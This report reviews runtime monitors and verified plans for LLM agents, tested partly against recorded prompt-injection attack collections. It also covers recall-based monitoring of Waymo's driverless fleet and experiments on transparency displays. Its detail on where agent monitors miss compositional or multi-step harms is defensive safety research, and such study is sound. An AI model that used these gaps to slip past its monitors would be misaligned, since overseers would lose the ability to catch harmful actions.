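Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in LLM agents. They judged runtime monitoring the most mature form of enforcement, but found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They also rated the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims "Very Low", meaning that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. When they repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten eligible studies that the first search should have caught.

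**Rule languages.** *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step. For example, when an agent tries to make a payment, a rule might check whether the amount exceeds a limit and, if so, ask the user to confirm. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, and each rule took milliseconds to check. Such rules are easy to read, but someone has to write one for each hazard.

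**Temporal monitors** check each call against earlier calls, as the refund rule does. Agent-C, a system covered in the review, applies such rules while the model is still writing the call and steers it towards a compliant one. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion rate from 66.1% to 70.6%. The agent probably completed more tasks because it received a permitted alternative instead of a refusal.

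**Probabilistic early warning.** ProbGuard learns from recorded runs how an agent tends to move between situations, then estimates the chance that the current one will lead to a violation. Suppose 200 earlier conversations each included two failed identity checks, and the agent went on to attempt a refund in 60 of them. After two failed checks, the monitor would put the risk at 30% and could bring in a person before the attempt. Dantas and colleagues report that ProbGuard cut unsafe behaviour by about 65% in household agents. In driving tests, its longest warning without false alarms was about 16 seconds. Its estimates depend on new runs resembling the recorded ones, and an update to the agent's model could make them differ.

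**Verified plans.** *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a flowchart of calls and conditions, and a program tries to prove that every path through it obeys the rules. In the paper's example, an airline agent plans to look up a reservation, check that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and cancel it. The program rejects this plan because the agent must first check that the passenger hasn't already flown part of the trip. The model then repairs the plan. During the run, a monitor checks each call in case the agent departs from the plan. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for another route.

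A plan can also cover duties that a blocking monitor can't enforce by itself. If an agent must read a file back after writing it, a monitor can block a bad write, but it can't make the agent do the read. The verifier can confirm that every successful path through the plan includes that read.

He and colleagues compared SOTERIA with several alternatives. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 50 airline tasks:

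| | No checks | AgentSpec | SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 64% | 62% | 88% |
| Completed without a violation | 52% | 56% | 88% |
| Runs without a violation | 82% | 86% | 100% |
| Cost per task (US cents) | 32 | 34 | 80 |

SOTERIA had no violations with any of the four models on any of the three sets of tasks. The monitor blocks calls using the same rules that He and colleagues used to count violations, so it should reach 100% compliance if it works correctly. When they removed the monitor and kept the verified plans, compliance on the airline tasks was 80% with one model and 58% with another.

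The rise in completed tasks is better evidence, since enforcing the rules doesn't guarantee it, but it did not occur in every test. On a set of longer file and document tasks, Opus 4.6 completed 30% without checks and 19% with SOTERIA, although only 12% of the unchecked runs succeeded without a violation. AgentSpec's small gain in the airline test contrasts with its earlier results. The tasks and measures differed, and researchers testing their own system have less reason to refine a rival's rules.

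### What recorded traces leave out

Developers can easily test a monitor by replaying recorded runs through it. Kekatos and colleagues replayed runs from AgentDojo and STAC, two public collections of attacks on agents. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

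That false-alarm rate would make the rules useless for automatic blocking in most settings. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 420 would be real.

Much of the problem comes from the recordings, since none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs and only six of the 483 STAC runs contained an explicit approval. A rule that requires approval before a transfer will therefore flag every transfer, just as a simple list of risky actions would. Better logging could not fix this in AgentDojo, because the user sends only one message, at the start, and cannot approve anything later. In τ-bench, another collection, the simulated customer can reply throughout the conversation, and 52.5% of runs contained permission before the agent made a change. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many attacks a monitor would catch.

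Monitors did better when the trace included relevant history. On banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule about transfers with one that flags a transfer only if the payee doesn't appear in earlier account records. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. This comparison included only 25 harmless banking runs, but false alarms also fell clearly in a larger set of 700 from many models.

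A rule based on history also depends on that history being genuine. Kekatos and colleagues tested the effect of tampering with the record and found that a stricter rule about where a payee's details came from resisted the tampering they tried. The original and stricter rules gave identical results on untouched records, so a test without tampering would not have shown which was safer.

None of the attack collections recorded when each action happened, either, so the researchers could test the 24-hour consent rule only on logs they had written themselves. They propose that future collections record twelve facts about every event, including its time, the source of its data and any approval it relied on.

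### When blocking helps an agent finish its task

Reddy and colleagues found a case in which blocking some of an agent's actions made it both safer and more useful. They tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 50 simulated airline tasks in which the tools would carry out any properly written request, even one that the airline's policy forbade. In 78% of the failures, the agent left the booking database in the wrong state and no tool reported an error.

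Adding four checks that compared each proposed change with the database and the policy raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding on all five attempts at 26% of tasks, up from 8% without the checks. A forbidden cancellation usually ruins the task, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to finish correctly.

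Almost all of the gain came from one check, which tested whether a customer was entitled to cancel. It blocked 161 calls, all correctly. A check on baggage allowances blocked 42 calls, 40 of them by mistake. The researchers had written both checks by hand from the same policy, so an engineer needs to measure each rule's accuracy separately.

The benefit also depends on the tools. In a retail version of the test, the tools already blocked most forbidden requests, so extra checks had little to add. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% on the airline tasks, but that test was run only once.

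*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) reports much less encouraging results for two small open models on similar airline and retail tasks. The checks intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. After a block, the agents recovered in at most 21% of cases, and almost never on complex retail tasks.

These findings are compatible. Sah counted a run as successful only if the agent broke no rule along the way, while Reddy and colleagues judged the final state of the database. Even in the tasks where their checks intervened, success rose only from 14% to 33%. In one task the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times. Blocking raises success when a permitted route exists and the agent can find it, which is probably why SOTERIA's plans helped.

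### Do conforming actions lead to a safe outcome?

An agent can obey its company's rules in every action and still be unsafe. The rules might fail to forbid a harmful action or a harmful combination of actions, or they might not mean what the company intended.

Suppose an agent gives a supplier access to a shared folder so he can read a delivery schedule. An hour later, it saves a customer list in the same folder. The company allows each action, but together they disclose the customers' details to the supplier. A monitor that checks each tool call separately will miss this. To catch it, the monitor must check who can open the folder when the agent saves the list.

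*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou et al., 2026) gives a more serious example. An agent that plans medical evacuations obtains protected medical status for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and changes the cargo list. Each step is acceptable by itself, but the list now includes ammunition, which a protected medical aircraft must not carry. To catch this, the monitor has to combine the aircraft's status, its location and the wording of the cargo list.

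Their monitor tries each call on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the resulting state is permitted. In their simulations, a planner that ignored the policy reached a forbidden state in most missions without the monitor and in none with it. After a refusal, about four in five missions still reached an acceptable outcome. The researchers had defined the simulated world's locations and rules, but a company's copy of its own systems could easily leave out something that matters, such as a folder that copies its contents elsewhere.

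The rules themselves may be wrong, especially if a language model wrote them. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated plain descriptions of planning tasks into a formal language. Of its translations, 96.1% were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models may do better, and a refund rule is simpler than a full planning task.

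People can catch many of these errors. He and colleagues had a language model draft their rules and then compared them with the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. They still found wrong and missing rules when they later audited the results. The audit improved their rules, but a company would have to discover similar mistakes while its agent was serving customers.

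Replaying recorded runs also can't show how an agent would react to being blocked. The general rules of Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks. A live monitor could have intervened at that point, but the agent might then have stopped, asked for help or tried a different harmful action. Sah's low recovery rates are a reason not to assume that the agent would have finished the task safely. Dantas and colleagues suggest that refusals may be rare in these models' training data, so that errors build up after a block, but no study in their review tested this.

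### Monitoring a long-running model at OpenAI

All these gaps matter more in longer tasks. Suppose each action has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm that no rule covers. An agent that takes 20 actions has a 2% chance of causing such harm at least once, while one that takes 1,000 has a 63% chance.

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, trained the model further to behave as intended, and gave users more visibility and control. It also added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. In July 2026, it announced that it had restored limited access.

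The case supports checking agents after release as well as before, since use exposed problems that testing had missed. It is weaker evidence that monitoring sequences of actions prevents harm, because OpenAI made several changes together and their effects are hard to separate. Limiting access would reduce the number of failures even if the monitoring did nothing.

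## Monitoring deployed fleets: incident reports, recalls and regulation

OpenAI could pause its model while it worked on the failures, and only its own staff lost access. A company with thousands of driverless taxis usually repairs them while most of the fleet keeps carrying passengers. It also has to find the failures, using its cars' records, complaints, police reports and other people's cameras. Engineers and regulators call this work in-service monitoring.

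### The monitoring loop

In-service monitoring is a loop in which the maker or regulator collects events, finds a pattern, traces the cause, restricts or repairs the system, and checks that the repair worked. After the Huntington Woods crash, for example, Amazon could search its flight records for other take-offs close to a wire. Its engineers would then have to find out whether the drone's sensors missed the wires or its software detected them but still planned a bad path. The company could stop delivering to addresses with overhead wires before it knew the cause.

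Checking that the repair worked is the easiest step to neglect. A month without reported incidents afterwards may mean that the fault is fixed, that the drones encountered few wires, or that nobody noticed a near miss. To distinguish these explanations, Amazon would need to count take-offs near wires as well as failures.

### Safety cases and performance indicators

A safety case is the maker's documented argument that its system is safe enough, and later events can contradict its claims. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, therefore calls for makers to keep the case up to date after release and to attach safety performance indicators to its claims. Each indicator combines a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false as it stands, and the maker has to repair the system or change the argument.

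A safety case for a driverless taxi might claim that the car almost never passes a school bus with its stop arm out. It might support this with two narrower claims, that the car detects extended stop arms and that its software then keeps it stationary. Indicators for the narrower claims help engineers find the cause of a violation. But the maker also needs an indicator that counts every violation, because a car might pass a bus for a reason the safety case doesn't cover.

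A good threshold can expose a failed repair quickly. Suppose a fleet meets 500 stopped school buses a week, and its cars illegally pass one in 100. The maker repairs the software, claims that the cars now pass at most one in 1,000, and sets a threshold of three violations in a week. If the rate is now one in 1,000, the fleet will average one violation every two weeks and reach the threshold in only about 1.4% of weeks. If the repair did nothing, the fleet will still average five violations a week and have about an 88% chance of reaching the threshold in the first week. In that case, the maker would probably know within two weeks that the repair had failed.

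### How Waymo's school-bus fault came to light

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, Waymo traces its trouble with school buses to a software release that it deployed widely in mid-September 2025. The release changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and make the car drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

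The earliest evidence came from Waymo's field monitoring, which on 22 September detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past the extended stop arm. The company only later identified this as the first known case of the fault. The first citation followed on 25 September.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, learned from television that a Waymo had driven around a stopped school bus. An Atlanta station broadcast video of the incident in September, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives "Media Reports" as the prompt.

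School Transportation News' *NHTSA investigates autonomous Waymo rides after illegal school bus passing* reports that NHTSA also considered earlier incidents likely, because Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July and were adding about 2 million a week. There had been other incidents, but the mileage was weaker evidence than it seemed. Waymo traced the fault to software that was only weeks old, so nearly all of those miles predated it.

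Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed school buses. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after its monitoring recorded the first case.

The Austin school district had kept its own record of violations by Waymo cars, and in a letter of 20 November it listed 19 since the start of the school year. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools while children were boarding and leaving buses. Tanya Topka, who directed NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo whether it had done so, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall.

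A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo refused to suspend service at those times (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Waymo said it believed its software changes had made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

Nobody could yet know whether the repair worked, because the last cars had received it only three days before the district's letter. Pausing service for a few hours a day in one district would have given Waymo time to test it. But some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses.

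### Whether the school-bus repair worked

Within weeks, the district told NHTSA that five violations had happened in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios. Some of those cars may still have been running the old version, since the rollout lasted until 17 November. Matching each violation to the car's software version would have shown whether they were. By 1 December the district had counted a 20th citation, which it said came after the fix.

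Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and did not explain in the filing why the district had counted more. The district may also have counted cars that passed buses for other reasons.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs this from video and notes that five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, had not yet determined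 a probable cause.

The November fix stopped the software from prioritizing the free movement of buses over staying stationary, but it couldn't correct a wrong answer from a human assistant. An indicator for the original fault could therefore have shown no failures while cars kept passing buses. An automatic check of Waymo's own records could also miss the error, because the records would contain the assistant's statement that the bus had no active signals. The cameras on the bus provided evidence that didn't depend on the car or the assistant.

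On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was supposedly complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

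Both statements can be true. The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after the fix was much longer. To take invented figures, if NHTSA had found 19 incidents in the nine weeks before the rollout finished and 21 in the 35 or so school weeks afterwards, the average would have fallen from about 2.1 a week to 0.6. The later incidents do show that the violations had not stopped.

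The absence of citations for Waymo since March is stronger evidence of improvement. Austin's school district alone counted 20 violations in about 15 school weeks up to 1 December 2025. At that rate, there would have been about 27 in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November 2026, so having no citations is very unlikely to be luck. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it. Changes in enforcement, or in how often the cars met buses, could account for part of the drop.

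A weekly comparison of Waymo's logs with the school districts' camera records could have answered the question much sooner. The logs could show roughly how many stopped buses Waymo's cars had met and which software the cars were running, and the cameras recorded violations. Together, these records would have given a violation rate for the repaired software. The federal query began almost a year after the repair.

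### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo quickly restricted its cars over problems in freeway construction zones but had more trouble making a repair last. The dates up to June come from Waymo's earlier recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The October and November counts come from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which describes Waymo's later filing.

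| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again on 19 May |
| 16–29 June | | Waymo updates the fleet and begins to resume freeway trips on 25 June |
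| 1 October – 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | |
| 9 November | Three more incidents | California bars Waymo from its freeways on 11 November |
| 19 November | | Waymo files a recall, with the remedy still in development |

In April the cars drove past signs that closed the ramps, and Waymo responded with measures to help them identify closures. In May they drove between cones. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The June update addressed these causes and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Each round of changes dealt with the failures already found, but cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn.

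The incidents in the later filing begin in October, more than three months after freeway trips resumed. Perhaps the June repair worked until some later change undid it, or perhaps the cars met few difficult closures over the summer. Waymo could not tell which from mileage. It needed to know how many different closures its cars had handled correctly, because several cars that meet the same cones on the same night provide little more evidence than one. The 13 events in April and May, for example, fell on only three days.

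An engineer could compare road agencies' closure schedules with the cars' recorded positions and flag any car in a lane that was closed at the time. This would work even when the car had failed to recognise the construction zone. It would miss unplanned closures, but it could have shown over the summer how many planned ones the June software had handled. Waymo could also have reopened freeways to part of the fleet first and expanded service only after those cars had successfully handled enough construction zones.

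Waymo's own committees reviewed the April and May events within days, but people outside the company saw some failures firsthand. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade described a May trip in which his taxi sped up in a construction zone with police nearby. He recalled telling his fiancée, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo." Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared November clip of a Waymo trying to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

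California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited that incident, along with one in which three cars entered an active construction zone near Burlingame. It said that the repeated entries posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. The DMV's ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, which puts the burden of proof on the company. In the school-bus case, by contrast, the cars remained in service while NHTSA investigated whether the repair had worked.

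Waymo responded that the recent construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway trips in other states and continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) adds that, according to the newspaper's analysis of federal data, the fleet's crash rate per million miles was falling. That rate is relevant to whether Waymo should operate at all, but it doesn't address the DMV's narrower concern about workers in closed lanes.

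The November recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). For now, the only protection is to keep them off freeways. That should prevent further entries, whatever the cause, as long as the restriction works.

### Reporting and recall duties in the United States

Companies that operate automated cars must report crashes to NHTSA. They reported 927 crashes in a recent 12-month period, according to a California State Assembly document. But Waymo said that neither the school-bus fault nor the autumn closed-lane incidents caused a collision, so crash reports alone would not have revealed either problem.

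Recall law covers even defects that have not yet caused a crash. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA what the defect is, how it was found and how the company will fix it. With privately owned cars, the manufacturer must notify the owners, who may have to visit a dealer. Waymo owns its fleet and can update the software itself, so its recall may only document a repair it has already made. The filings still provide much of the public evidence about when Waymo found these faults.

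Recalls can arrive late, however. On the same day as the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another about police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May one of its cars had stopped for an officer, lost sight of him behind passing traffic, moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to AutoSpies and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall came more than six months after the crash, a delay AutoSpies attributes partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how the cars should handle such situations.

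A company can file a recall before it has a permanent fix. When Waymo did so earlier in 2026, it tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps as interim measures. NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing the final remedy. Waymo will have to submit one for the closed-lane recall too. Describing the remedy is easier than showing that it works, and the evidence for that may emerge only after the cars return to freeways.

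States also have powers over deployed fleets. New California rules let police cite the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave an area within two minutes. The citations should also give regulators incident data that does not depend on the company's monitoring.

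### The UN rules and the EU AI Act

As well as monitoring and reporting, the UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026 require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system that covers the automated system's whole life. Vehicles must also store safety-relevant data, according to UN News. Authorities can use these data to check a manufacturer's account of an incident, though the data may contain mistakes, as they did in the Austin bus case.

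The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply a regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell an approved vehicle in all of them without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. A country that votes for a rule under that agreement must consider adopting it into its own law but does not have to. The UN rules therefore do not, by themselves, oblige Waymo to monitor its American fleet.

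News reports differed on when the first global rules for self-driving cars would take effect. UN News expected them to do so in about a month, while François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party behind the rules, told AFP that he expected January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). His date is more credible for the 1958 agreement, which gives countries six months after formal notification to object to a new regulation, so one voted on in late June could not normally be in force by late July.

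The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, which it calls post-market monitoring. Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 days if someone has died. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

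The EU AI Act leaves most requirements for cars and aircraft to the EU's vehicle and aviation laws, so its monitoring duty will not apply directly to a driverless taxi or a delivery drone. The duty would probably not apply to a shop's refund agent either, because the agent would probably not count as high-risk. An autonomous system that screens job applicants generally would count as high-risk, and its provider would have to look for patterns of failure after release.

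### What incident counts leave out

Much of the evidence about a deployed fleet comes from the company that runs it. A company that looks harder for violations will find more of them, which gives it an incentive to look less hard. In the earlier example of 500 buses a week, a failed repair had an 88% chance of crossing the threshold in its first week. If the company's monitoring detected only a quarter of the violations, that chance would fall to about 13%. The company would also report about a quarter as many violations as an equally unsafe competitor that found them all.

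Regulators can reduce this incentive by penalising late or missing reports rather than high counts. They can also compare a company's records with an independent source. Suppose a school district's cameras record 20 violations, the company's monitoring finds 30, and 15 appear in both sets. The company found 15 of the district's 20, or 75%. If it also found 75% of the violations the cameras missed, its 30 are 75% of a total of about 40. The two sources together recorded 35 different violations, so about five went unrecorded.

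Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes the two sources miss cases independently. If darkness hides the same violations from both the cars and the bus cameras, the true total will be higher than the estimate. Even so, a regulator would learn more from the overlap between the two records than from either count alone.

Redaction limits what outsiders can check. In its query, NHTSA says that most of the incidents came after the school-bus repair, but the total is redacted, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether "most" means six incidents out of 11 or 600 out of 1,000. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold their descriptions of crashes as confidential business information. Protecting software details may be reasonable, but the number of times cars passed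 school buses reveals little about how the software works.

The missing mileage discussed earlier causes a similar problem, since outsiders cannot calculate each company's crash rate from the 927 reported crashes. California collects some mileage figures, and the Assembly document records more than 9 million test miles there in the year to November 2025. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, but without mileage, a resident could not tell whether the cars had also become more dangerous.

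## What transparency displays do to operators' reliance

An operator of an autonomous system has to judge individual actions, such as a take-off or a turn, often within seconds. Transparency displays show her what the system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Designers hope that she will use this information to accept the system's good decisions and reject its bad ones. In experiments, such displays have often helped people accept good advice, but there is much less evidence that they help people catch bad advice.

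### Kinds of display

Many experiments use a three-level transparency model that Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. At level 1, the display shows the system's current state, goals and intent, so a drone supervisor's screen might read "taking off to the east". Level 2 adds the reasoning, such as "avoiding a wire to the west", and level 3 adds the projected outcome, such as "will clear the wire by 3 metres". *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) traces the model partly to Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives her surroundings, understands them, and anticipates what will happen next.

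A display can also show the system's confidence, for instance a 90% likelihood that the path is clear. Xu et al. include such likelihoods in level 3, but treating them separately is more useful. A supervisor can check a claim about a wire against the camera picture, but she has nothing to check the 90% figure against.

### From display to decision

A display improves a decision only if five things happen:

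1. The information is accurate.
2. The operator notices it.
3. She understands it.
4. It moves her trust towards the system's trustworthiness.
5. She changes her reliance in the right cases.

An operator supervising forty drones might have a screen for each one that marks wires near its take-off path. If a drone's camera misses a wire, the screen will wrongly show a clear path. If the camera detects the wire, the operator still has to look at the right screen in time, understand that the "3 metres" it shows is a forecast, expect less of this take-off than of others, and order the drone to hold. Even if her trust is well calibrated, she may not act on it, because trust is only one influence on reliance.

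If each step had a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier steps had succeeded, the display would improve only 59% of the decisions it could have improved. An experiment that measures only whether people understood or liked a display doesn't test the last two steps.

### An experiment with 200 missions

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) studied how transparency affects people's decisions. They asked 131 undergraduates to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and detectability, how much each of these mattered for the mission, and conditions such as rain along the route. A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle, and participants had up to 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The Recommender was right on 75% of missions.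 Participants learned in training that it would sometimes be wrong, and they found out after each mission whether it had been.

Every participant completed 100 missions with each of two displays. The simpler display corresponded roughly to level 1 and showed how heavily the Recommender weighted each capability. The fuller display covered all three levels. It showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each capability, which conditions it took into account, how much it added or subtracted for them, and the resulting scores.

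The fuller display therefore exposed the Recommender's mistakes. If the program had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, and if it had miscalculated the effect, the chart showed the wrong number. On a tenth of the missions with correct advice, the Recommender made a harmless mistake, so participants who rejected its choice whenever they spotted an error would sometimes be wrong.

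| | Simpler display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (hit rate) | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct rejection rate) | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (c; negative means leaning towards agreeing) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload rating (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust rating (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

At these rates, participants rejected about 10.5 good recommendations per 100 missions with the simpler display and 6.8 with the fuller one. They accepted 7 bad ones and 6.8, respectively. The extra information cut under-reliance by about a third but left over-reliance almost unchanged, even though it showed where the Recommender had made mistakes.

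Overall, participants chose the right vehicle on about 82.5% of missions with the simpler display and 86.5% with the fuller one. When they practised without the Recommender, they were right on about 83%. With the simpler display, the Recommender saved them time but did not make them more accurate. They did better than they had alone only with the fuller display. The comparison with practice is rough because the practice came first and covered only 20 missions.

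### Is a bias towards agreeing a problem?

Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers that transparency may lead people to over-rely on wrong advice, because it increased their bias towards agreeing. But someone whose adviser is right three times in four ought to lean towards agreeing. If both kinds of error cost the same, the bias that gives the most correct choices is

c = ln(1/3)/d′,

where 1/3 is the ratio of wrong advice to right advice. This comes to −0.61 with the simpler display and −0.51 with the fuller one. Participants' actual bias moved from −0.25 to −0.39, so on average they agreed too seldom with both displays, and the fuller one brought them closer to the best balance.

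The warning matters more when accepting bad advice does more harm. If accepting bad advice does three times as much harm as rejecting good advice, the best bias is zero. Above that ratio, the operator should lean towards rejecting. The drone supervisor in the earlier example gained one minute from a successful automatic drop and lost twenty from a failed one. With the students' rates, the fuller display's higher hit rate would save her about four minutes in 100 drops, but she would lose about 135 minutes to the bad drops she still accepted. The fuller display did not provide the help she needs with catching failures.

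### Stated confidence

In the same experiment, 67 of the participants also saw how confident the Recommender was in each choice. The training explained that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, and both figures were accurate.

Participants clearly used these labels. When the Recommender was highly rather than somewhat confident, they decided faster, their hit rate rose from 87% to 91%, and their correct rejection rate fell from 74% to 64%. Yet over all the missions they were no more accurate than the 64 participants who saw no labels. The labels changed how willing people were to agree but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Tatasciore and colleagues had thought that low confidence might prompt people to study the fuller display more closely, making it more useful on those missions, but they found no evidence of this.

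Part of the reason may be that the labels could improve accuracy only slightly. Even a "somewhat confident" recommendation was more likely to be right than wrong, so a participant who rejected every recommendation with that label would have lost accuracy. The labels could help only participants who combined them with their own assessment of the vehicles. According to the signal detection model, a person with a d′ of 2 who always favored the recommendation by exactly the right amount would choose correctly on 87.3% of missions without the labels and 88.8% with them. An experiment of this size could easily miss a gain of 1.5 percentage points, and real people would probably gain less.

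Pilots had far more to gain from confidence information in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe. An automated aid helped the pilots make decisions about ice during flight. Those who saw the aid's confidence in each case were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. The aid was right 89% of the time when it reported high confidence and only 25% of the time when it reported low confidence.

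If high-confidence and low-confidence advice were equally common and each decision had two options, a pilot who always accepted the advice would be right 57% of the time, and one who accepted it only when confidence was high would be right 82%. Many of the pilots did reject all low-confidence advice, which worked well on average but meant they also rejected the quarter of it that was right.

Confidence information is most useful when it separates cases in which the operator should rely on the system from cases in which she should not. If a supervisor relies on a drone only when its confidence is above 95.2%, readings of 99% in clear weather and 97% in thin fog lead her to the same decision.

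How busy people are may also affect whether graded advice helps them. In a 2014 study where participants had a second task to do, Wiczorek and Manzey found that alarms with several levels of warning worked better than on-off alarms. Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from graded advice when people judged whether a pattern contained more blue or orange dots. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that busy people depend more on stated confidence because they have less time to check the advice.

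### Getting people to check

Reminding people to check a display carefully may not help them catch errors. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports an experiment with a similar vehicle task, in which some participants received feedback whenever their trust was inappropriate. The feedback told them to take their time and check the display carefully. It did not improve their accuracy or add to the benefit of a more transparent display, which again made people more accurate. The feedback didn't specify what to look for, and some participants may already have been checking as well as they could.

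Higher stakes had more effect. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) varied how much money depended on each decision and let participants pay to check the advice with a calculator. When more money was at stake, participants checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, but also reported a higher workload.

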